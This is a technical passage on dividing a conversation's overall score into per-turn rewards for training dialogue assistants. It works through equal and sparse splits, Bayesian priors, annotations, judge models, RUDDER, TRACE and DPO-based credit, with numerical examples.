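An equal split gives every reply 0.2, including the seventh. More data improve this only a little. Suppose many conversations share the first six turns, and bad advice is rare enough that their average score stays close to 8. The rule for the most even rewards then gives the first six replies 0.8 each, or 4.8 in total. After the seventh reply the expected score is 2, so the rewards for the last four turns must total 2 − 4.8 = −2.8, or −0.7 each. These negative rewards make the seventh reply look harmful, but they do the same to the three harmless replies after it.

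A penalty on absolute values does no better with the original score. The penalty is 12.4 for the reasonable division, but only 2 for any division without negative rewards. Sparsity is a much better assumption if we first subtract the usual score of 8, because giving one reply −6 and the other nine 0 then describes the conversation accurately. However, we still can't tell from the conversation alone which reply should get the −6.

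Other conversations can help locate the −6. Suppose one has the same first six turns but a sensible seventh reply, and scores 8. Blaming an early turn would then require a reward of +6 later in that conversation to cancel it. Counting each branch once, this doubles the penalty, so minimizing the penalty puts the −6 somewhere in the last four turns of the conversation with the bad advice. If the data also contain several continuations after the bad advice, and all of them score 2, the explanation with the smallest penalty is a single −6 on the seventh reply. The sparsity penalty picks out the right reply here, but only because the transcripts branch just before and just after it.

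Suppose a user needs six steps to recover a locked account, and the conversation scores 6 if the assistant gets all six right and 0 otherwise. For a single successful conversation, the equal split gives each step 1 point, which fits the user's need for every step. The sparsest division gives one step all 6 points, as if the other five did nothing, and that step could be any of the six. A penalty on absolute values is the same for both divisions, so it can't be used to choose between them.

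Even the most even rewards become very uneven when failed conversations are included. Suppose the assistant gets each step right half the time and always continues to the sixth turn. After a correct first step, the chance of complete success is 1 in 32, so the expected score is 0.19 and the first step earns a sixth of that. In a successful conversation, the rewards for the six steps are about 0.03, 0.07, 0.16, 0.41, 1.16 and 4.16. With a penalty on absolute values that counts each branch once, the sixth step gets all 6 points, because any credit for an earlier step would have to be cancelled by a negative reward wherever a later step failed. With either penalty, a developer would conclude that the sixth step matters most, although a mistake at the first step harms the user just as much.

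## Adding turn annotations, ratings of partial conversations or a judge's opinion

Penalties on uneven or non-zero rewards favor certain patterns of rewards regardless of what the replies did. A developer can instead get judgments of the replies from an annotator who reads the transcript, a user who rates the conversation before it ends, or a judge model. These judgments give a first guess at each turn's reward, which the developer can then correct using the conversation score.

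### How a score corrects a first guess

Suppose an annotator guesses that three replies earned 1, 4 and 1. We can treat these guesses as the means of a prior, a probability distribution describing what we believe about the rewards before we see the score. We trust the first two guesses more than the third, so we give the three guesses variances of 1, 1 and 4, and assume their errors are independent. The user then scores the conversation 9, which we assume is exactly the sum of the three rewards.

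The guesses add up to 6, so 3 points are missing. The third turn has 4 of the 6 units of variance, so it gets 2 of the missing points. The other two turns get half a point each, so the estimate is (1.5, 4.5, 3).

If our beliefs follow a normal distribution, the general formula is

r̂ = m + C1 (S − 1ᵀm) / (1ᵀC1)

Here m is the list of prior means, S is the score and 1 is a column of ones. C is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and shows how much the errors in different guesses vary together. The term in brackets is the missing amount, and each turn gets a share in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the total. If the rating is noisy, we add the noise variance to the denominator, which makes the correction smaller. A noise variance of 6 would halve it, giving (1.25, 4.25, 2).

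The score also makes us more certain of the turns' rewards, reducing their variances from 1, 1 and 4 to 0.83, 0.83 and 1.33. Rating the whole conversation again can't reduce them further, because we already treated the score as exact.

If the three guesses have equal variances and independent errors, each turn gets one of the missing points, and the estimate is (2, 5, 2). The middle reply is still 3 points better than its neighbours, as the annotator guessed. No score could change this, because the covariance between the total and the difference of two rewards is the difference of their variances, which is zero. The differences between turns therefore come entirely from the prior. Another annotator's guesses of (4, 1, 1) would become (5, 2, 2), which fits the score equally well. If the prior means are also equal, the estimate is the equal split.

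Scores affect the estimated rewards a little more when conversations share turns. In the running example, suppose annotators estimate the reward as 1 for either opening, 6 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and that their errors are independent and have the same variance. We then have three estimates of the reward for asking: 1 from the annotators, 10 − 6 = 4 from the conversation with the good answer, and 4 − 0 = 4 from the one with the poor answer. Their average is 3. For guessing, all three estimates are 1, so asking comes out 2 points ahead even though the annotators rated the openings equally.

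This gap depends on the annotators' belief that an answer earns the same after a question as after a guess. If they had thought that a good answer earned 9 after a question and a poor one earned 3, all three estimates for asking would have been 1, and the gap would have disappeared.

### How many turns need annotations

Adding another kind of data helps only if it rules out turn rewards that the conversation scores allow. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity when neither contains all the information in the other. But they observe that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguity within a single environment. For example, whole-conversation ratings and noisy demonstrations of good behaviour both leave potential-based shaping undetermined, so combining them would not determine how credit is divided among turns, but exact annotations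 of single turns would.

Without further assumptions, we need one annotation for each free potential. The running example has two, so two annotations are enough if we choose the right turns. If we know that a good answer after asking earns 6, then asking earns 4 and a poor answer after asking earns 0. Annotating the poor answer as well only gives us a consistency check. If the annotator gives it 2, the annotations are inconsistent with the scores, which put the two answers 6 points apart. The second annotation must be for guessing or for one of the answers that follow it.

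In a longer tree, each annotation fixes the difference between the potentials before and after a turn. The potentials are zero at the start and at every ending, so the annotations determine every turn's reward once a chain of annotated turns connects each unfinished history to the start or to an ending.

This is a lot of work. The earlier tree with ten branches at each of five turns needs 11,110 annotations.

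A model that generalizes across turns can greatly reduce the number of annotations needed. If rewards in that tree depend only on a reply's position and kind, four exact annotations, each at a different position, are enough to determine the four constants that the scores don't. In practice, more would be needed to average out the annotators' errors, and the result is only as accurate as the assumption that replies of the same kind earn the same reward.

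A more serious problem is that annotators may rate a reply's local quality instead of the turn reward, which is its contribution to the conversation score. Readers can more easily judge whether a reply is clear, polite and relevant. The hot-water advice might be all of these. An opening question might look unremarkable and still make the rest of the conversation possible.

Conversation scores can correct a simple mismatch in scale between turns' quality ratings and their rewards. Suppose a turn's reward is b + kq, where q is its quality rating from 1 to 5. If the coat conversation has ratings of 4, 1 and 5 and a score of 6, then 3b + 10k = 6. If a two-turn conversation has ratings of 4 and 4 and a score of 7, then 2b + 8k = 7. Solving these gives k = 2.25 and b = −5.5, so the rewards in the coat conversation are 3.5, −3.25 and 5.75. This works only if a turn's contribution to the score rises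 linearly with its quality rating. If annotators systematically underrate clarifying questions, collecting more of the same annotations will make us more confident in the wrong rewards.

### Ratings before the conversation is over

Users can give information about single turns without having to divide a score. Suppose users rate the coat conversation 5 if it stops after the opening question, 4 if it stops after the hot-water advice and 6 if it continues to the end. If each rating is the sum of the rewards so far, subtraction gives

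r₁ = 5
r₂ = 4 − 5 = −1
r₃ = 6 − 4 = 2

A turn's reward is generally the rating after the turn minus the rating before it. Each partial rating determines the potential of one unfinished history, so we need as many partial ratings as we would turn annotations. Subtraction also increases the noise. If two independent ratings each have a standard deviation of 2, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

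The main difficulty is that a rating of a partial conversation may not be the sum of the turn rewards so far. After the assistant's opening question, the user's coat is still stained. One user might rate the conversation 1 because it hasn't solved anything, and another might rate it 7 because it is going well. The second rating is a forecast, and the difference between successive forecasts is the change in expected score, which is a different definition of credit.

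Another problem is that the first turn's reward includes whatever rating the user would have given before the assistant replied, which is at least 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The result also depends on which users stop early. If impatient users leave after the question and rate the conversation 1, while a typical user would have rated it 5 at that point, subtracting successive ratings makes the question look 4 points worse and the next reply 4 points better. Stopping conversations at random would avoid this bias, though users might resent the interruption and give lower ratings.

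### Comparing parts of conversations

Comparisons can also determine turn rewards if raters compare parts of conversations. Skalse and colleagues call these parts fragments and let them start and stop anywhere. Their Theorem 3.8 shows that unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step that can occur. Under the same noise model, comparisons of whole conversations cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping.

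The difference is that fragments include single turns and the empty fragment, whose total is zero. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer a turn with reward r to nothing with probability p, then

p = eʳ / (eʳ + 1), so r = log(p / (1 − p))

If they prefer the turn 95% of the time, its reward is log 19, or about 2.94.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Suppose raters always know which fragment is better but press the wrong button 5% of the time. They would then choose a 1-point turn over nothing 95% of the time, and a 6-point turn just as often, so the formula would give both a reward of 2.94. Even if the noise model is right, large rewards are hard to measure because raters would rarely make mistakes. They would wrongly choose nothing over a 6-point turn about once in 400 comparisons, and over a 7-point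 turn about once in 1,100. The formula also requires knowing how consistent the raters are. If their choices are twice as sensitive to differences in reward as we assumed, every estimated reward will be twice its true size.

Even without noise, comparing each turn with an empty fragment gives the sign of its reward, and comparing turns with each other gives the order of their rewards. This would distinguish the solution where asking earns 5 and guessing earns 1 from the one where asking earns −2 and guessing earns 6. However, Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments noiseless comparisons determine little more than signs and order, so the sizes of the rewards stay unknown.

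It may be easier to ask raters which of two replies helped more than to ask whether the hot-water advice was better than an empty fragment, which is an odd question. If raters only compare single replies, adding the same constant to every turn reward changes none of their choices, but one conversation score determines that constant. Suppose comparisons put the opening question 6 points above the hot-water advice, and the final correction 3 points above it. If the advice has reward x, the three rewards add up to 3x + 9. The conversation's score is 6, so x = −1 and the rewards are (5, −1, 2).

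Raters would have to judge what each reply added, given the conversation before it, and ignore how good that conversation already was. If they instead judge replies by regret, meaning how far each fell short of the best available reply, the same calculation does not recover the turn rewards.

### Facial expressions as a guide

People often react to a reply without anyone asking them to rate it. Lee and colleagues used these reactions to guide the division of the survey score in their recorded video conversations. A classifier looked at the listener's face and gave each turn a signal of 1 if the expression was positive and 0 otherwise. They then trained a reward model that could read only the text, using the combined loss

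λ × (error in the conversation total) + (1 − λ) × (error in matching the facial signals)

where both errors are mean squares and λ sets their relative weight.

If the model could give every turn its own reward and the total error were ordinary least squares, the best solution to this loss would add the same amount to every facial signal in a conversation, as the prior formula does with equal, independent variances. The survey score would set the average reward, and the facial signals would determine all the differences between turns. Lee and colleagues calculated the total error with randomized return decomposition, which also favours even rewards. This would shrink the differences, but their pattern would still come from the facial signals.

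A model that reads only text can't predict every smile, and the measured differences were much smaller:

| Training signal | Squared error in the survey score | Extra reward when the listener looked positive |
|---|---|---|
| Survey score only | 172 | 0.007 |
| Facial expressions only | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| Both | 177 | 0.063 |

Adding the facial signals made the average difference nine times larger but hardly changed the error in the total. The turn rewards changed considerably, but the survey scores provided almost no basis for choosing between the two versions.

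Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to train the language model Llama 2 and asked 300 crowd workers to evaluate its replies. The workers judged that replies met the positivity criterion 44% of the time after training on both signals, compared with 27% for the original model, 25% after training on faces alone and 16% after training on the survey score alone. The model trained on both signals did best on six of the eight criteria. This is encouraging evidence that the two signals are useful together, but it comes from a single training run and doesn't test the credit given to any particular turn.

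The method assumes that a listener's expression indicates how a turn will affect the final rating. Lee and colleagues tested part of this by asking people to read the dialogue and predict whether the next utterance would make the listener feel positive. The predictions were on average 0.087 higher for utterances after which the listener looked positive. So expressions are related to what readers expect listeners to feel at that moment, but this doesn't show that they are related to how listeners feel about the conversation half an hour later. A listener may smile out of politeness, or look uncomfortable during the exchange that later makes the conversation worthwhile.

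### Asking a language model to divide the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the facial rule with a judge model. It gives OpenAI's o3-mini a transcript and the survey score, and instructs it to divide the score among one speaker's utterances. The parts can be positive, negative or zero, but they must add up to the score. A second version also gives the judge a written description of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions. Both versions use the judge's numbers as labels to train a smaller reward model that reads only the text. Wang and colleagues used a similar judge as a training baseline, but its parts had to be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so it could not mark any reply as harmful.

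The squared error in the survey score fell from 177 with the earlier method to about 25 with the text-only judge and 24 with the multimodal one. This error measures only the accuracy of the totals, although the paper presents the drop as a more accurate decomposition. The average difference in reward between turns followed by a positive expression and other turns was −0.001 for the text-only version and 0.012 for the multimodal one, so both were less closely related to the listener's reactions than the earlier method was.

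People's evaluations of the trained models did not follow the error in the total either. On 150 new samples from the same collection of conversations, the earlier method scored highest for emotional connection, positivity and willingness to use the assistant again. The two new versions led on the other six criteria. Many of the differences were small, and each method was again trained only once.

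Even when turn rewards must add up to the survey score, judges can disagree about a turn. In one recording, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The text-only judge gives the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, perhaps because it shows interest, while the multimodal judge gives it a clearly negative one. The paper suggests that the listener's expression or voice may have shown discomfort. That is plausible, but the survey score can't confirm it, since both judges were given the same instruction to match the score. The paper also acknowledges that small changes in the prompt's wording can change the turn rewards significantly.

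A judge's turn ratings can still be wrong after we adjust them to add up to the conversation score. Suppose the true rewards in the coat conversation are (5, −1, 2), and a judge gives (4, 3, 2). These add up to 9 instead of 6, so we subtract 1 from each and get (3, 2, 1). The errors change from (−1, 4, 0) to (−2, 3, −1). The total squared error falls from 17 to 14, but the hot-water advice still looks helpful, and the other two rewards are now further from the truth. Subtracting the same amount from every turn removes the judge's average error but doesn't correct any errors in the differences between turns.

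### Importance scores that need not add up

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that turn rewards add up to the conversation's score. Its training data come from role-played conversations in which two agents have private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. GPT-4o scores how well an agent achieved its goal, then uses the full conversation to rate the importance of each of the agent's utterances from 0 to 1. Each turn's reward is the goal score multiplied by the importance. In a conversation that scores 8, two replies with importances of 0.75 and 0.5 earn 6 and 4, which add up to 10.

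A reward model learns to predict these rewards from the history and the reply alone. Yu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose each reply based on that reply's predicted reward, without adding rewards from later turns. They compared four ways of assigning rewards on the 14 hardest scenarios. A model that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations averaged a goal score of 6.76 out of 10.

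| Turn rewards | Goal score after training | Goal score when choosing among candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full score to every turn | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Full score to one selected turn | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Parts that add up to the score | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Importance scores with no fixed total | 7.21 | 6.97 |

In the last column, the reward models were used only to choose among several replies written by the imitation model. Yu and colleagues argue that dropping the fixed total lets the judge use its understanding of the conversation more freely. The training results fit this explanation, but the order of the last two methods reverses when the reward models choose among replies. Neither result shows which rewards are more accurate, because both measure only how useful the rewards were.

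The judge benefited from seeing how conversations ended. Yu and colleagues' best model, whose rewards also covered building the relationship and gaining knowledge, scored 7.81. When the judge could see only the history before each reply, the score was 6.69, slightly below imitation. This supports having annotators read finished transcripts. However, knowing the result could lead a judge to credit any reply that came before a success.

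Four people also annotated the utterances in 20 conversations. Their annotations correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with each other and 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's, so the judge broadly agreed with them about which replies mattered. But a judge's division of credit also has to reflect what caused the outcome, and people and models can make the same mistake about that. If a charming remark comes just before the friend agrees to watch the comedy, both may credit the remark, even if the friend would have agreed without it. Testing this would require replacing the remark and seeing how the conversation then went.

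### Tracking a simulated user's feelings

A simulated user can provide a number after every reply. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play users who need support, put pressure on the assistant, have lost trust in it or are meeting it for the first time. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The conversation score depends only on their final values. It is 0 if neither has changed, 100 if both reach the scenario's targets and −100 if both reach the values that represent failure.

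For training, Zhu and colleagues gave each turn a reward equal to half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. These rewards don't usually add up to the conversation score, because the score depends on how far each scenario's targets are from its starting values. Applying the scoring formula after every turn and subtracting consecutive scores, as with partial ratings, would have given rewards that add up exactly to the conversation score.

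Instead, they made the turn rewards sum to zero. The credit for turn t is

A + α(rₜ − r̄)

where A is the advantage that GRPO gives the whole conversation, rₜ is the turn reward, r̄ is the average turn reward in that conversation, and α is a weight, which they set to 15. If A is 0.5 and three turns earn 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04, their credits are 1.55, −0.70 and 0.65. The average is still 0.5. This is again the prior formula with equal variances: the outcome sets the average credit, and the simulator supplies all the differences.

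Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 213 new scenarios. Its score rose from −22.4 to 22.4. When they didn't subtract the average turn reward, it reached 10.0, and when they used no turn rewards, it reached −4.9. The turn rewards helped the model improve the simulated users' final state.

Keeping the average credit unchanged doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because each reply gets credit for the immediate change in the user's state and not for its later effects. A firm refusal that annoys a user at first but earns respect two turns later would get low credit. In the scenarios where users put pressure on the assistant, the model trained with turn rewards still scored much higher than the one trained without them (0.2 versus −16.0), so the benefit outweighed this problem there, at least with simulated users.

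Real users might react differently. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 human judgments comparing pairs of assistants, and the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.82 with the training simulator's. That supports using the simulator to judge which assistants are better overall, but it doesn't test the numbers after each reply, which they acknowledge are noisy. When a different language model played the users, the trained model's score fell from 22.4 to 16.6. The drop was larger in the scenarios about comfort and rapport, perhaps because the two simulators had different ideas of what makes a reply warm.

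## Defining turn credit as the change in expected score

Annotators, judge models and simulated users all estimate turn rewards that the conversation scores don't determine. Another option is to define how the score is divided among the turns instead of looking for a hidden reward. A natural definition is to credit each turn with the change it makes in the expected final score.

With unlimited scored conversations under a given policy, we could determine the expected score from every history exactly. Changes in expected score are therefore identifiable, even though turn rewards in general are not.

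In the running example, suppose the assistant asks half the time and gives a good answer half the time. The scores of 10, 4, 7 and 1 are then equally likely, so the expected score at the start is 5.5. It rises to 7 if the assistant asks and falls to 4 if it guesses, so asking gets a credit of 1.5 and guessing gets −1.5. After asking, a good answer raises the expected score from 7 to 10 and gets a credit of 3, while a poor one lowers it to 4 and gets −3. Good and poor answers get the same credits after guessing.

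The credits for asking and answering well add up to 4.5, which is the score of 10 minus the starting value of 5.5. The values in between cancel in every conversation, as potentials do. We can add the 5.5 to the opening reply's credit to make the total equal the score, so that asking earns 7 and guessing earns 4. Leaving it out makes the credits easier to read, because 5.5 is the expected score before the assistant does anything.

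In the coat conversation, the invented averages from the first section give the three replies credits of 2, −2 and 1, so the hot-water reply counts as a mistake.

In the ruined conversation about organizing files, the expected score stays close to 8 for six replies, drops to 2 after the bad advice in the seventh, and stays there. The seventh reply therefore earns −6 and the others earn about 0. The definition produces this result without assuming that rewards should be even or sparse.

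### Why the credit depends on the policy

The definition gives a single answer only once we have chosen a policy. If the assistant improves until 90% of its answers are good, the value after asking becomes

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

A good answer now earns only 0.6, and a poor one earns −5.4. The conversation scores haven't changed, but a good answer is now close to what we expected.

A different policy can reverse the sign of a credit. Suppose the assistant always answers badly after asking and well after guessing. The value is then 4 after asking and 7 after guessing, so asking gets a credit of −1.5. This is accurate for that assistant, because its questions do lead to worse conversations, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether a better assistant should ask.

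If we calculate values under the best possible policy, each credit shows how much the reply lost compared with the best alternative. The value is then 10 at the start, 10 after asking and 7 after guessing, so asking earns 0 and guessing earns −3. Good answers also earn 0, and poor answers earn −6.

Turn credit depends heavily on the policy. The six-step account recovery scores 6 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. If the assistant gets each step right half the time, a mistake at the first step lowers the expected score by only 0.09, because the conversation would probably have failed anyway, while a mistake at the last step lowers it by 3. If the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, the same mistakes lower it by 5.65 and 5.94. With a reliable assistant, the credits therefore match the user's experience that any mistake ruins the conversation.

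A reply's credit changes when the assistant improves, because the reply's contribution depends on what the assistant does next. A clarifying question, for example, is only useful if the assistant uses the answer well. For training, the current policy is the right choice, because the aim is to find out which replies to make more probable now. For diagnosis, the deployed policy is a sensible default. A developer who wants to compare two versions of an assistant should calculate both sets of credits under the same policy.

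### Forecasting the score with RUDDER

*RUDDER* uses changes in expected reward for training. After each step of an episode, a neural network predicts the episode's total reward, and the change in that prediction becomes the reward for the step. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which retains information from earlier steps.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) groups this method with the least-squares, equal-credit and random-sampling methods because they all divide an episode's total among its steps. RUDDER's network is trained to predict the average episode total given each history, under the policy that produced the data. That average has only one value at each history, whereas least squares may have many solutions.

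The paper calls a division of reward optimal if the expected sum of all later rewards is zero after every action. The credits in the running example meet this condition. After asking, a good answer earns 3 and a poor one earns −3 with equal probability, so the average is zero. For any step after the first, the paper proves that the condition requires an expected reward of

q(hₜ, yₜ) − q(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

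where q(h, y) is the expected score after reply y in history h. The first reply earns its whole expected score, which is 7 for asking and 4 for guessing.

"Optimal" here means that the rewards make learning easier, because a learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward without waiting for later ones. It doesn't mean they are the true rewards, and it applies to one policy at a time. If the answers keep their rewards of 3 and −3 but 90% of them are now good, the expected later reward after asking is 2.4 instead of zero. The network therefore has to update its predictions as the policy changes. Outdated predictions slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best as long as the rewards add up to the score.

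To keep the totals exact, RUDDER adds the last prediction error as an extra reward at the end. If the network predicts 9.2 for a conversation that scores 10, the extra reward is 0.8. The extra reward doesn't correct errors in earlier predictions. If the network predicts 6 after the question when the true value is 7, the question gets 1 point too little and the answer gets 1 point too much.

The paper also describes a problem it calls explaining away. The last part of an episode may contain enough information to predict the total, so the network can ignore the earlier action that caused it. If a user ends a conversation by saying that the stain has gone, a network could predict a high rating from that message alone and learn nothing about the advice that removed the stain. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the changes between successive steps, so it must remember early events to predict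 the total.

An LSTM also suits this purpose because its memory tends to stay the same unless something relevant happens, so its predictions do too. A network that makes a fresh prediction at every step will produce small random changes in its predictions, each of which becomes a spurious reward. The paper acknowledges that its own method can also produce spurious rewards and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

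On three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the standard methods, and its lead grew with the delay. The results were more modest on 52 Atari video games, where RUDDER learned faster than the baseline algorithm on 32 and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. The improvement was greatest on games with long delays. Conversations with a single rating at the end also have long delays, but the experiments don't show how well a network could predict those ratings from partial transcripts.

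*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes a reward model already trained to score complete responses, applies it after every token and uses the change in score as that token's reward, so it doesn't need to train a new network. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" in its answer gets the most credit. The rewards add up to the score of the response minus the score of the prompt alone, so they don't change the best policy.

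But the changes in any function of the history have this property if the function gives the right score at the end. Nothing in the reward model's training makes its score for half a response equal to the average score of the possible completions. Li and colleagues report that training with these rewards works better than putting the whole score on the last token, which is a reason to use them but doesn't show that they measure changes in expected score. They are more likely to mismeasure those changes in conversations, where a reward model might give a low score after a useful clarifying question because the user's problem is still unsolved.

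### Measuring progress towards a known answer with TRACE

If a task has a known correct answer, a language model can measure progress without predicting a score. *TRACE* does this for agents that answer questions by searching through documents. After each tool call, it calculates the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before training assigns to the correct answer, given the transcript so far.

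Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This is zero if the frozen model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The remaining gap, d, is −ℓ plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The credit for a tool call is

log(d before the call / d after the call)

Halving the gap always gives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. In one comparison, two calls each raise ℓ by about 3.55. The first, from −5.12 to −1.57, receives a credit of 1.18. The second, from −10.66 to −7.11, receives only 0.41 because it closes a smaller share of the gap. If credit were the change in ℓ, both calls would receive the same amount. The choice of scale therefore affects how TRACE divides credit, whereas a change in expected score is already in the units of the score.

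When these credits are summed, the intermediate values also cancel, so an agent can't earn more by repeating a search that adds nothing. But the sum measures how much evidence the agent has collected, not its score, and an agent could find all the evidence and still give the wrong answer. TRACE therefore adds the turn credits, with a weight of 0.2, to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

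The training credits also look ahead. A search may only return a list of links, and the gap may not close until the agent opens one of them. Each turn therefore gets a weighted average of its own change and the next two, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for a software company's earlier name made little progress until the sixth turn, when it reworded its search. The changes for the fourth, fifth and sixth turns were −0.14, +0.43 and +5.44, so the fourth turn's credit in training would be

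(−0.14 + 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.64 × 5.44) / 2.44 ≈ 1.51

A turn that slightly widened the gap gets a substantial reward because it came shortly before a successful search. Turns near the end also get an extra share of the outcome advantage. The paper acknowledges that these adjustments break the exact cancellation. To find out what a particular turn did, a developer should therefore look at the one-step changes instead of the training credits.

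The paper trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents, and on three other benchmarks that use the open web:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, average of four tests | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
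| 30 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30 billion parameters, average of four tests | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

Both methods used the same training data, tools and final reward, so the improvement probably comes from the turn credits. How the credits are computed also matters. In further experiments with the smaller model, replacing the log ratio with the change in ℓ reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score from 35.5 to 32.4. Looking too many turns ahead reduced it to 28.9, slightly below GRPO. Each variant had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

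TRACE needs a short answer known in advance, and its paper says it may not suit open-ended assistants. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a known answer. They run an agent several times on the same question and group the final answers by meaning. A turn earns credit if it makes the answers in the group its run ended in more probable, and more credit if that group is common and the retrieved documents support it.

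Hu and colleagues warn that the most common answer can be wrong. A turn that leads the agent towards that answer can then earn positive credit. Rated conversations don't require treating the most common answer as correct, because a model can learn to predict the rating from a partial transcript, but making those predictions accurate is difficult.

### Reading credit from a trained policy

A trained policy can also provide turn rewards without a separate value model. RLHF usually maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best policy for this objective reveals the score it maximizes. For a response y to a prompt x,

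score(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

where π is the best policy and π_ref is the reference policy. Comparisons don't depend on the constant, so direct preference optimization (DPO) can train a policy on them without fitting a separate reward model.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues extend the formula to individual steps. Their steps are tokens, but the argument also works for whole replies if each reply leads to a known next history. The turn reward is then

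β log(π(y | h) / π_ref(y | h)) = r(h, y) + V(h′) − V(h)

where r is any decomposition of the score, h′ is the next history, and V is the expected reward-to-go under the best policy, minus the expected penalty. A reply that training has made twice as probable earns β log 2. The right-hand side is another potential-based shaping, with V as the potential.

This selects one set of turn rewards from all those that fit the comparisons. For any policy, the probabilities of the possible replies must add up to 1, so the log-ratio rewards satisfy

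Σ π_ref(y | h) exp(reward / β) = Σ π(y | h) = 1

in every history, where the sums run over all possible replies. In other words, the reference policy's average of exp(reward / β) is 1.

To see that only one set of rewards meets this condition, start with any decomposition r and look for a potential Φ that makes r + Φ(h′) − Φ(h) meet it. Substituting and rearranging gives

Φ(h) = β log Σ π_ref(y | h) exp((r(h, y) + Φ(h′)) / β)

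The potential is zero at every ending, so the formula gives its value one turn before the end, then two turns before, and so on back to the start. Since this determines every value, there is exactly one solution.

In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives each reply a probability of one half and β is 3. If we start with the whole score on the last turn, the potential after asking is

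3 log(½e^{10/3} + ½e^{4/3}) ≈ 8.30

The same calculation gives 5.30 after guessing and 7.16 at the start. The credit for asking is therefore 8.30 − 7.16 = 1.14, and the credit for guessing is 5.30 − 7.16 = −1.86. A good answer gets 1.70 and a poor one gets −4.30, whether it follows asking or guessing. The policy with these log ratios asks 73% of the time and gives a good answer 88% of the time.

Asking and answering well earns 2.84 in total, which is 10 − 7.16. The log ratios don't contain the 7.16, so we can't recover it from the policy. If every conversation scored 100 points more, the policy and all the credits would stay the same.

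Changes in expected score satisfy a similar condition, that the policy's ordinary average of the credits is zero in every history. Each definition adds one equation for every unfinished history, which is just enough to fix the potentials that comparisons leave free. The two definitions are also the same in the limit. As β grows, the log-ratio credits approach the changes in expected score under the reference policy, and as β shrinks to zero, they approach the changes under the best policy:

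| | Ask | Guess | Good answer | Poor answer | Starting constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, even policy | 1.50 | −1.50 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 5.50 |
| Log ratio, β = 3 | 1.14 | −1.86 | 1.70 | −4.30 | 7.16 |
| Log ratio, β = 1 | 0.64 | −2.36 | 0.69 | −5.31 | 8.66 |
| Expected score, best policy | 0.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 | −6.00 | 10.00 |

The credit for every turn therefore depends on the choice of β and reference policy. This is not a problem in training, because the developer has already chosen both as part of the objective, but the choice is harder to justify for diagnosis. Changes in expected score are easier to explain because they require only a policy and are measured in points.

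The log ratios of any policy meet the condition, even if its training went badly, because its probabilities always add up to 1. For example, before training, the policy is the same as the reference, so every reply gets a reward of 0. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't show that the rewards fit the scores. They fit only if training finds the best policy, or something close to it.

There is limited evidence that it does this well enough to assign credit. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log ratios were lower for the incorrect words and similar for most of the others. This is a good sign because the raters had compared only whole summaries, but Rafailov and colleagues describe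 the evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. Some methods for training on dialogue use the same ratio as an implicit turn reward.

### Inaccurate values and lucky users

The main practical objection is that nobody has an accurate value for every history. An error in one value gives too much credit to one turn and too little to the next, without changing the total. But we can check a value directly, unlike a hidden turn reward. If we continue the conversation many times from the same history, the average score estimates the value.

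Suppose the scores of these continuations have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 continuations from before a turn and 100 from after it, the standard error of the turn's credit is about 0.28. Checking every turn of a twenty-turn conversation this way takes about 2,000 continuations. Real users can't restart a conversation, so in practice this requires simulated users, and the credits are only as realistic as the simulation. An easier check is to group many real histories with similar predicted values and see whether their average final score matches the prediction. This can reveal general bias in the value model, but not an error about one turn.

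Using the full history also avoids one problem with short descriptions of a turn. In the earlier example, asking looked worthless because the assistant asked more often when the problem was hard. An assistant that sees only the transcript can't base its reply on anything else, so among conversations with exactly the same history, the choice between asking and guessing is random, and the difference in average score is the effect of the reply. The bias can return if the value model leaves out part of the history or if the data come from several assistants that served different users.

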